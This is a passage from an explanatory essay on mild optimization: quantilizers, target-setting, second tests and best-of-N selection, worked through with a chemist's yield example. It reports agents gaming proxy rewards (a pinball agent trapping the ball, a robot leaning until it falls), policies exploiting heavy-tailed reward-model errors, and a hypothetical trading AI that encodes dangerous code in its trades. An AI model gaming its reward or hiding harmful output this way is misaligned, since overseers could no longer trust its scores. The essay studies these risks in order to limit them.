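The study's headline figures of 36 million molecules, 24 made and 7 active, match the combined totals for the gonorrhoea search and the search from scratch. With the other two searches included, the totals are 58 million molecules, 40 made and 8 active. The best gonorrhoea compound reduced the number of bacteria in infected mice about a thousandfold compared with no treatment. One of the six active compounds from the search from scratch worked against a drug-resistant skin infection in mice.

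Restricting a system to manageable options can exclude the successful ones, as the zeros and ones in the table show. For gonorrhoea, chemists attempted 27 of the designed molecules and made only two. None of the five finalists built on the first *S. aureus* fragment could be made at a normal cost and speed, so the researchers simplified the fragment. They could then make 16 molecules, but these had lost nearly all the activity. Of 12 molecules they bought that contained the original fragment, six worked.

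A molecule that kills bacteria in a dish is also a much smaller achievement than a cure. AIhub's *Using generative AI, researchers design compounds that can kill drug-resistant bacteria* (September 2025) reported that the team was exploring related compounds with the drug developer Phare Bio and preparing the best candidates for further preclinical work. People still have to do that work and the trials that follow. A list of molecules may also contain potent poisons, so it is safe only while responsible people decide which ones to make.

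### Adding a second, independent test

Laboratory tests also caught prediction errors in these projects. When Krishnan and colleagues first checked their fragment predictions on existing molecules, only 7 of 66 predicted hits for gonorrhoea and 19 of 130 for *S. aureus* were active. The program was wrong about 85 to 90 percent of its selections, but it was still useful because testing the molecules on bacteria gave results that did not depend on its errors.

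The chemist can use a second test in the same way. If it passes every correctly measured process but only one in 1,000 faulty ones, the faulty share at a target of 95 falls from 75 percent to 0.3 percent, and the average true yield of the processes that pass rises from 59.5 to 87.5. The test can be slow and expensive, since only about 13 processes in a million reach it.

But the second test should have a lower target than the first. Processes that measured 95 or more got there partly by luck, and only about 12 percent of the correctly measured ones would reach 95 again on a fresh instrument. If she requires 80 on the second instrument, 89 percent of the correctly measured processes pass, compared with about 1 in 740 of the faulty ones, which are ordinary apart from staining the first sensor. Faulty processes then make up 0.4 percent of those that remain.

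All this depends on the second test failing for different reasons than the first. Suppose one stain in 20 also fools the second instrument:

| Second test | Faulty processes that survive it | Faulty share of what passes both |
|---|---|---|
| None | all | 75% |
| Independent | 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Independent except for 1 stain in 20 | 51 in 1,000 | 13% |
| Same kind of sensor | all | 75% |

A third or tenth test with the same weakness would leave the 13 percent almost unchanged.

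Tests that look different can share a flaw. Brookes, Park and Listgarten (2019), in *Conditioning by adaptive sampling for robust design*, simulated a search for brighter fluorescent proteins. They fitted a statistical model to real measurements and treated it as the truth. Then they trained three predictors on 5,000 proteins from the dimmest fifth of the data: a single neural network, a group of five and a group of 20. Search methods that followed the predictions alone still ended up with proteins that scored well on the predictors but were dim according to the first model. Averaging 20 networks removes errors that differ between them, but not errors they share because their training data included no bright proteins.

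The second test can also lose its independence. If an engineer uses its results to train the system or steer its search, the test becomes part of the target, and the system may learn to pass it in unintended ways. The chemist should keep the test's results out of her search and use the test only on processes she has already chosen.

### Refusing scores that look too good

If faults cause most of the very high readings, the chemist could also set a maximum. Suppose every stained sensor reads exactly 100. If she accepts only readings from 95 to 99, she rejects all the faulty readings and loses just 14 percent of the correctly measured successes.

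A maximum works even better if she can be flexible about the target. Every fault in her pool reads above 95, so the range from 90 to 95 contains none, and the processes there have an average true yield of 83.3. Without a maximum, the best she could do was 79.0. An aspiration-based agent has such a maximum built in, although its designers included it for other reasons.

The advantage depends on knowing where the faulty readings fall. If the stained sensors give readings spread evenly between 95 and 100, a maximum of 99 removes only a fifth of them, and the faulty share of what passes falls only from 75 to 73 percent. An agent that cheats on purpose and knows the maximum can report 98.

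Setting a maximum score also discards the best of the real successes, which matters most when true values have a heavier tail than the errors. Predictors differ in how far their highest scores can be trusted. Stokes and colleagues tested the 99 molecules that their network ranked highest in a library of drugs under development, and 51 inhibited growth, compared with 2 of the 63 ranked lowest. Within the top group, higher scores still went with a better chance of success, so a maximum would have removed the most promising candidates. However, their most celebrated find, halicin, ranked 89th, so removing only the very top of the list would not have excluded it. In the simulated protein search, by contrast, the highest predictions from the methods that went astray could belong to dimmer proteins than more moderate predictions did.

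Whether to leave out the highest-scoring options depends on what the designer assumes about errors in the scores. Quantilizers, which include those options, give the best guarantee when the designer knows only how much harm the base distribution does on average. If the designer assumes that scores become unreliable especially quickly near the top, the best rule can exclude the top. Someone who knew the exact distributions of true values and errors could calculate the best score to aim for and wouldn't need to pick at random, but that calculation can be very sensitive to small mistakes about the distributions.

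Adding a maximum slightly weakens the guarantee against unknown harm, because fewer actions remain and each becomes more likely. The limit on harm is about 35,000 times the pool's own harm for the window from 90 to 95, compared with 32,000 times for everything above 90. If a good second test is available, the chemist does better to retest a reading of 100 than to reject it outright.

### Raising the target in steps

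Brookes and colleagues developed their method for designers who want to sample from the base distribution but keep only rare successes. They use a predictor that gives each candidate x a range of possible scores, so x has some probability of success instead of simply passing or failing. Conditional sampling then becomes

c(x) = b(x) × P(success given x) / p

with b and p as before. Sampling from this directly is hopeless when p is tiny, so the method starts with an easier target:

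1. Draw candidates from a model of the base distribution and predict their scores.
2. Set a temporary target that some of them can reach, such as a high percentile of the predictions.
3. Give each candidate a weight, and retrain the model on the weighted candidates.
4. Draw new candidates from the retrained model, raise the temporary target, and repeat.

The weight is

b(x) / r(x) × P(score ≥ temporary target, given x)

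where r(x) is the probability of x under the model that produced it. The second factor favours candidates that are likely to succeed. The first is the correction used in importance sampling, and here it undoes the effect of the retraining. Without this correction, each round would build on the distortions of the last, and the search would drift to wherever the predictor was most optimistic.

Brookes and colleagues compared eight methods in the protein simulation, and this one produced the brightest proteins. The methods that work by sampling used 10,000 samples per run. They ran each method only three times per predictor, and the true brightness came from a fitted model instead of a laboratory. In a simpler demonstration of why the correction matters, they trained a predictor on half of a one-dimensional range. In the other half, it predicted ever higher values while the true value fell to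 zero. The corrected search stayed out of that region because the base distribution gave it little probability.

The correction has a drawback that two of the same researchers, Brookes and Listgarten, had pointed out a year earlier in *Design by adaptive sampling* (2018). They objected that rival methods tied to their initial data couldn't explore properly, and suggested that this was why their own uncorrected method did better. The uncorrected method should suffice if the predictor is perfectly unbiased, but a designer who wants scores beyond anything in the data can rarely know that the predictor is unbiased.

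Somebody therefore has to choose how far to move from familiar designs. Fannjiang and Park (2025), in *Reliable Algorithm Selection for Machine Learning-Guided Design*, make this choice with a statistical test. The user lists options, each a design method with its settings, and defines success, for example as at least 10 percent of the designs exceeding some threshold. For each option, the procedure predicts how that option's designs will score and corrects the prediction with measured examples that the predictor never trained on. It then tests the hypothesis that the option falls short. With 20 options and a permitted error rate of 10 percent, the procedure selects an option only if its p-value is at most 0.5 percent. The probability that any selected option falls short is then at most 10 percent.

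This procedure is a satisficer that returns an empty list if no setting passes. If several pass, the user can choose the one that stays closest to familiar designs. But the guarantee holds only if the user knows how much more or less common each measured example would be among the new designs. In Fannjiang and Park's simulated protein and RNA tasks, using estimates of these ratios also often led to successful settings, though without the guarantee.

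Even with perfect ratios, measured examples quickly become less informative as new designs move away from the original pool. Suppose the chemist has measured 1,000 processes from that pool, and a new pool differs from it only in how common each yield is. By the usual formula for weighted samples, her measurements are as informative as about 370 taken directly from the new pool if its average yield is 60, but only 18 if its average is 70. To keep her estimates reliable, she should move in small steps and take new measurements after each one.

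### Why steps don't reduce the total pressure

Suppose the chemist sets thresholds of 60, 70, 80, 90 and 95 in turn. If she can generate new processes above each level in their original proportions, she needs only about 80 draws per success instead of 294,000. But the five steps apply 2.7, 2.8, 4.1, 5.4 and 3.2 bits of selection, which still add up to 18.2. The processes she ends up with are as rare in the original pool as if she had found them by drawing from it directly.

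Gradual retraining has the same property. Another commenter on Jermyn's essay proposed repeatedly training a model on its own outputs, asking only for "pretty good" biology each time, while the model's standard for "pretty good" slowly rises. If each round keeps the better half of the outputs, 18 rounds can make an action 262,000 times as likely as at the start. Jermyn agreed that a gradual path might be less likely to jump from human-like behaviour to something alien, but did not find this very comforting because a continuous path could also lead from an average person to a very dangerous model.

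The total can even grow when a project consists of several separate choices. Taylor illustrated this with two games. In each game, a player names a number between 0 and 1 and scores that number. All numbers are equally likely in the base distribution. A quantilizer that picks from the top 12.5 percent in each game separately will name two numbers above 0.875. A player choosing from the base distribution would do that only once in 64 times, so if all the harm comes from such pairs, the quantilizer makes harm 64 times as likely.

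The quantilizer could instead choose both numbers together, from the top 12.5 percent of pairs ranked by total, which are the pairs that add up to at least 1.5. These include the harmful pairs, but also many others, such as 0.6 and 0.95. Harm becomes only 8 times as likely. The average total falls from 1.88 to 1.67, because the quantilizer applies 3 bits of selection instead of 6. To get the same 8-fold limit with separate choices, a designer would have to admit the top 35 percent in each game, for an average total of about 1.65.

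A long project involves many more than two choices. If each of ten choices is drawn from the top 12.5 percent of options, a particular combination can become about a billion times as likely as it would be without selection, even though each choice looks mild.

The multiplication doesn't matter if each choice does separate harm and the harms add up, because the total then rises at most 8-fold, however many choices there are. Many jobs come close to this, and Taylor thought that selecting choices separately was usually not dangerous. Her counterexample is an AI that buys or sells one share every minute. Ordinary trading would make either choice half the time, so if each trade is counted separately, the AI seems able to double the harm at most. But suppose another computer records every sale as a 1 and every purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes runs the result as a program. The AI's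 trades could then spell out the code of a dangerous AI, a sequence that ordinary trading would produce with a probability of one in 2^1,000,000.

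## Setting the target: what is gained and what is risked

The chemist can improve her pool and add a second test, but she still has to choose a target. A higher target increases yield but adds risk, so to compare targets she has to measure yield and risk in the same units.

### Yield and risk in one table

Take her original pool, where measured yields average 50, one process in 100,000 gives a faulty reading and one in a million is disastrous. Suppose a disaster costs as much as 10,000 points of yield, or 100 batches at a perfect yield. Running a process at random then carries an expected harm of 0.01 points. Selection can multiply that by at most 1/p, where p has to include the faulty processes because they pass too. Subtracting this worst-case harm from the average true yield gives her a guaranteed balance:

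| Target | Mean true yield | Worst-case expected harm | Guaranteed balance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62.2 | 0.06 | 62.1 |
| 75 | 72.5 | 1.6 | 70.9 |
| 80 | 76.1 | 7.4 | 68.7 |
| 85 | 78.8 | 41 | 37.6 |
| 95 | 59.5 | 746 | −687 |

The best of these targets is 75. Raising the target from 60 to 75 adds 10.3 points of yield and at most 1.5 points of harm, but raising it again to 80 adds only 3.5 points of yield and up to 5.7 of harm. On a finer scale, the balance peaks between 76 and 77 and stays within half a point of that peak from 75 to 78, so she gains little by looking for the exact best target. At 85, the balance is lower than the 50 points she would get by running a process chosen at random.

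Without the faulty readings, about 3.4 processes in a million would pass at a target of 95, and the chance of picking a disastrous one could be as high as 29 percent. With them, 13.4 in a million pass, and the chance is at most 7.5 percent. The lower risk is little comfort, since it arises only because three quarters of the processes that pass are now duds.

The balance assumes that every disastrous process passes. If disastrous processes are only more variable than the rest, with a standard deviation of 15 instead of 10, the expected harm at a target of 85 is only about 0.4 points, and 85 becomes the best of the five targets. By choosing 75, she gives up 6.2 points of average yield to protect against the worst case, in which every disastrous process passes.

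### If the estimates are wrong

She is unlikely to know the disaster rate to within a factor of ten. The guaranteed balance changes as follows if her estimate of one in a million is too high or too low:

| Target | Disasters ten times rarer | One in a million | Disasters ten times more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 62.2 | 62.1 | 61.6 |
| 75 | 72.4 | 70.9 | 56.5 |
| 80 | 75.3 | 68.7 | 2.5 |
| 85 | 74.7 | 37.6 | −333 |
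| 95 | −15 | −687 | −7,405 |

The best target is 80 if disasters are ten times rarer and 60 if they are ten times more common. The last column also applies if she has the disaster rate right but passing is ten times rarer than she thinks, because the harm depends only on the ratio of the two rates. (This assumes that the average yields stay the same.)

She stands to lose far more by setting the target too high than by setting it too low. If she chooses 75 and disasters turn out to be ten times rarer than she thought, she misses out on 2.9 points. If she chooses 80 and they turn out to be ten times more common, she loses 59 points compared with a target of 60. When she is unsure, she should therefore favour the lower target.

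She is also much less likely to misjudge the pass rate by a factor of ten when the target is low. With a few hundred draws, she would find that about 16 percent of processes reach 60. To see 100 processes pass, she would need about 16,000 draws at a target of 75 and about 7.5 million at 95.

### Setting the strength of selection from the proxy's error

All of this requires her to put a price on disaster. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen proposed starting instead from something a designer can measure, which is how accurate the proxy is on ordinary actions. In the simplest version, k is the average size of the proxy's error over the base distribution, ignoring its sign. Selecting the best-scoring fraction q can multiply the average error by at most 1/q, for the same reason that it can multiply harm by at most 1/q. The true value of the selected actions therefore averages at least

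average proxy score − k/q

and the designer chooses the q that makes this as large as possible.

The chemist's average error, k, is about 3.6 points in size. At a target of 60, the selected processes measure 65.3 on average, but k/q is 22.5, so the guaranteed average true yield is only 42.8. The guarantee is highest, at about 51, when the target is also about 51, which nearly half of her processes reach. She can find this target by starting low and raising it until the average excess over the target, counting zero for processes that fall short, drops to k. For the best target to be 80, her average error would have to be about 0.004 points, some 900 times smaller than it is.

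The guarantee is so low because it allows for all the error in the pool falling on the selected processes and making them look better than they are. With her well-behaved errors, a target of 60 gives an average of 62. Gillen acknowledged that bounds of this kind are usually loose, but thought this one was right for the purpose. Selection favours errors that make a process look better, so he expected the bound to get closer to the actual average as selection gets stronger.

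In Gillen's full version, the agent has a probability distribution over what people might value, and a test measures how well that distribution predicts the value of ordinary actions. The agent considers every set of values consistent with the test result and chooses the mix of actions that does best in the worst case. Better evidence about the proxy permits stronger selection. In the simplest version the best mix is always a quantilizer, but in the full version it sometimes leaves out the highest-scoring actions.

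### Objections to the rule

The designer needs a trustworthy limit on the proxy's error, but theory may supply only a very loose one. In Gillen's example, a program that recognizes handwritten digits has an estimated true error rate of 1.8 percent, while the theoretical limit is about 16 percent. If the chemist's limit were nine times too high, she would accept practically every process by following the rule. Testing the proxy on fresh examples gives a tighter limit, though only for actions similar to the ones tested. One reader objected that classical learning theory, which supplies many of the theoretical limits, wrongly predicts that neural networks will fit their training data too closely and then fail on new data.

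Another reader pointed out that the rule limits the damage from Goodhart's law but doesn't eliminate it. Gillen agreed that the rule would still slightly favour actions whose value has been overestimated.

An agent that knows how its proxy errs may not need a separate limit, because it could maximize the expected true value instead. Suppose the chemist knows that the stained sensors give readings spread evenly between 95 and 100. She can calculate that a process with a reading of 94 has an expected true yield of 85, while one with a reading of 97 has an expected true yield of only about 59, so she would choose the first without any rule about q.

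Gillen's team explored this idea in 2023 at AI Safety Camp, a research programme. The *AISC team report* finds that the approach works if the agent's beliefs about the errors are right. If they are wrong, the agent is maximizing its own estimate of the expected value, which is another proxy. Adding uncertainty about the estimate only recreates the problem one level up. *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*, an online essay the team drew on, asks why a mixture of several approximate goals should be safe to optimize if each is unsafe by itself.

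Some of the team's examples suggest that setting a target by trial and error is risky. In one, the errors cluster around −1, 0 and 1, and the expected true value rises and falls more than once as the score increases. If true values lie between −0.5 and 0.5, an action that scores 0.4 is probably worth about 0.4, but one that scores 0.6 is probably worth about −0.4. Someone who tested targets up to 0.4 would have no warning of the drop. When the report came out, the team had not finished testing soft optimization (another name for mild optimization) as a way to cope with imperfect beliefs.

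Developers who train language models on a reward model usually limit selection by penalizing average divergence from the original model. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso show that this can fail when the reward model's errors have heavy tails. A policy can behave normally almost all the time and very occasionally give an answer that the reward model scores far too high. Its divergence stays small and its average score can be arbitrarily high, yet its true value is no better than the original model's.

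### Experiments with milder selection

In 2019 Carey compared quantilizers with pure imitation and with agents trained to maximize a proxy. He used three simulated tasks and gave each a proxy that differed from the real aim:

| Task | Proxy | What the maximizing agent did | Quantilizers compared with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | Distance to the right | Stayed on the right-hand hill instead of going to the finish | Somewhat worse |
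| Hopper (a one-legged robot) | Forward lean | Leaned forward and fell over | Much better at q = 0.01, otherwise similar |
| Video Pinball | Game score | Trapped the ball between two bumpers, where it bounced indefinitely | Somewhat worse |

The maximizing agents gamed the proxy on all three tasks and did worse than the quantilizers on the real aim. But quantilizing clearly beat simple imitation on only one task, at one setting. Carey ran each method with five random seeds. He reports results for q values of 0.5, 0.25, 0.1 and 0.01, although his description of the method gives a range from 0.125 to 0.5.

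In theory, quantilizers should have done best at Video Pinball, the only one of the three tasks where their guarantee applies. They didn't, possibly because there was too little data. Carey had 380 recorded pinball games, so the top 1 percent was about four games, compared with about 38 of his 3,835 Hopper recordings. In Hopper, the people whose robots leaned further forward also tended to perform better, so the proxy was a good guide among ordinary attempts. Even the strictest setting, q = 0.01, applies only 6.6 bits of selection, about as much as a target of 73 requires in the chemist's pool. These experiments therefore provide little evidence about ambitious targets.

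Newer tests use language models and select from many more candidates. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a method close in spirit to Gillen's, in which the right strength of selection depends on the reward model's average squared error ε² and on how common good answers are. Suppose good answers have a base probability of p, with p at most 1/16, and compare any selection method with a policy that always draws a good answer. In the worst case the method falls short of that policy by at least

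¼ × √(ε²/p)

If the typical error is 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, the unavoidable shortfall is 0.025 when one answer in 100 is good and 0.25 when one in 10,000 is. Making good answers 100 times rarer therefore makes the shortfall ten times larger.

The proposed method computes a cutoff score and picks an answer above it, with probability proportional to how far the answer exceeds the cutoff. The setting β determines how strongly the method selects, so drawing more candidates doesn't make the selection more extreme. The best β is roughly ε × √p, which a designer may not know.

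In one comparison, the small language model Phi-3-Mini produced 8,192 answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. With the smallest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6 percent compared with an unselected answer, while the new method raised it by 0.9 percent. With the largest, best-of-N raised accuracy by 13.1 percent and the new method by 12.4 percent. The quality of the reward model mattered more than the method of selection. The comparison slightly favors the new method because the researchers used the β that gave the best results.

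Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, call this method overly conservative because it penalizes all unusual answers alike. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal features on typical answers, then lower the score of any answer for which the network predicts badly. They compared accuracy at the best number of candidates with accuracy at 512:

| Problem set | Reward model alone | Reward model with penalty | Penalty alone |
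|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3% to 71.5% | 82.6% to 81.1% | 81.3% to 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5% to 8.5% | 12.3% to 10.1% | 13.6% to 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard (mixed reasoning) | 17.3% to 1.7% | 18.5% to 11.0% | 22.9% to 22.1% |

Choosing the best of 512 takes at most 7.6 bits, less than the chemist's target of 80, yet it eliminated nearly all the accuracy on BBH-Hard. On the two sets where the model did worst, the best policy was to ignore the reward model and choose the most typical-looking answer. That policy can't meet a target that no typical answer reaches. The penalty protects the designer by steering away from unfamiliar answers, but a hard target may require an unfamiliar one.

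A designer who can obtain some true scores can use HedgeTune to look for the peak. In one test in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, the proxy misranked only the top 5 percent of answers, and soft best-of-N with a well-chosen setting beat ordinary best-of-N by about 10 percent once there were around 50 candidates.

According to the theorem behind HedgeTune, true reward has at most one turning point as selection gets stronger, but this can't hold for every proxy. Suppose answers are good only if they fall between the 50th and 60th percentiles of the proxy or between the 99.999th and 99.9999th. With best-of-N, the chance of a good answer peaks at two draws, falls almost to zero by 20 and peaks again at about 256,000. A designer who stops at the first peak is safe but may miss a much better one.

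*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies Simon's term to language models. Its method requires an answer to reach a threshold for harmlessness and then maximizes helpfulness. With GPT-4 as the judge, it beat a leading alternative on helpfulness by a margin of 22.3 percent while still meeting the harmlessness threshold. But the method applies "good enough" only to safety and maximizes the ambitious part of the task, so its success doesn't show that ambitious targets are safe.

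### When half a cure is worth nothing

A chemist who lowers her target loses a few points of yield. But for some tasks, meeting a lower target is worthless. For example, a drug that almost works may cure nobody. Lowering the target then means giving up the task, so the choice is whether to attempt it at all.

Let s be the rate of genuine successes in the base distribution, V the value of one success, d the rate of disasters and D the cost of one. Among the actions that pass the test, a fraction s/p are genuine successes and at most d/p are disasters. Since p appears in both, it cancels, and even in the worst case the attempt is worth making if

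s × V > d × D

Suppose the chemist's customer will pay only for a process whose measured yield of 95 is accurate. In a million processes, 3.4 qualify and one is disastrous, so a success must gain more than 29 percent of what a disaster loses, or about 2,900 yield points, to justify the risk. If she runs every process that passes until she has a genuine success, there is up to a 23 percent chance that a disaster comes first.

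The faulty readings don't affect this comparison. A second test that removed them would save her time, but it would raise the chances of success and disaster in the same proportion unless it also removed some of the disasters. To improve her odds, she has to increase the ratio of s to d, with a better pool or a test that detects danger.

Most language-model benchmarks are also all-or-nothing, since an answer is either right or wrong. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* says this is probably why its method and best-of-N often scored about the same. When all correct answers are equally good, best-of-N with a well-chosen N is already close to the best possible. According to the paper, the differences should be larger where graders also judge the reasoning, as with a mathematical proof.

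Few real goals are this absolute. A treatment that slows a disease has some value, and so does a list of promising molecules. A developer who describes a task as all-or-nothing may be ruling out a safer target that would still have been worthwhile.

### Whether useful targets are safe enough

When Taylor set out the theory of quantilizers, she left open whether they could achieve enough to matter. She asked how an organization with a superintelligent AI could use a conservative agent, such as a quantilizer, to greatly reduce the risk of a global catastrophe, for example by shutting down rogue AI projects. She suggested working out which capabilities this would require, then checking whether a conservative agent could provide them.

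Jermyn doubted that quantilizers would make generative models much more useful for AI safety, though he suspected that he had missed something in one part of Taylor's argument. A model that proposes one plan of the kind a good person might write is very unlikely to take over the world, but also very unlikely to solve hard problems in quantum chemistry. Selecting among such plans makes both more likely. A commenter expected this trade-off to matter less than the danger that the base distribution was unsafe to begin with.

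Whether an ambitious target is worth the risk depends on how many successes there are for each disaster and how much good or harm each does, not just on both being rare. A system that proposes chemical calculations may produce a thousand correct solutions for every dangerous output, but the ratio may be lower for a system that proposes plans for running a country. Jermyn's objection is strongest when success and disaster require the same abilities, as in his example of the biologist.

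The case for modest targets is that a system can be useful without doing anything extraordinary. Gillen wanted an assistant for AI safety research that could run a specific experiment or solve a specific mathematical problem. He suggested that a system that picks from the top thousandth of human actions, which takes only 10 bits of selection, would be roughly as capable as one person in a thousand. He warned against trusting this comparison too far. Many copies of the assistant might get through a lot of research, although people would still have to combine the results.

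The chemist's figures also favour modest targets. The most she can gain in average true yield from her pool is 29 points, at a target of 86. A target of 75 gives her 78 percent of that gain, and a target of 60 gives 42 percent. The limit on harm, by contrast, rises at an increasing rate as the target goes up.

This argument fails if the value of actions has a heavy tail. If one drug in a million is worth more than all the others together, a modest target gives up most of what the search could achieve. Yudkowsky thinks only an extreme feat would prevent disaster, which puts nearly all the value in the tail. People who hope that AI will help through a large amount of ordinary research place most of the value in the middle of the distribution, so for them a safe but modest system is worth a great deal.

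### When rivals raise their targets

Even a developer who has found a sensible target may not keep to it. One reader of Gillen's proposal remarked that it will always be tempting to let a system optimize a little harder. Each small increase does little damage, so developers may not notice that they have gone too far until it is too late. The reader concluded that developers would need a way to coordinate limits on optimization. Gillen conceded that people would be tempted to bypass his rule, but thought the temptation would be slightly weaker if the limit came from theory than if somebody picked it by hand.

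The chemist's table shows how rivalry could push a target up. Suppose two firms both use a target of 75, and a firm with a higher yield than its rival takes business worth 5 points from it. A firm that moves to 80 gives up 2.2 points of guaranteed balance and gains 5. Its rival then does better to follow and give up 2.2 points than to stay at 75 and lose 5. Once both are at 80, neither takes business from the other, and each is 2.2 points worse off than at 75. Neither moves on to 85, because it would give up another 31 points to gain 5.

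The result is worse if other people bear most of the harm. A firm that pays for only a tenth of the harm from its disasters will judge its targets as if disasters were ten times rarer. By that measure, it prefers a target of 80 even without a rival and loses only 0.7 points by moving to 85. With 5 points of business at stake, both firms end up at 85, where the guaranteed balance is 37.6, counting everyone's losses. Making the firms pay for all the harm from their disasters would bring them back to 80. To get back to 75, they would need an agreement that let each firm check the other's compliance.
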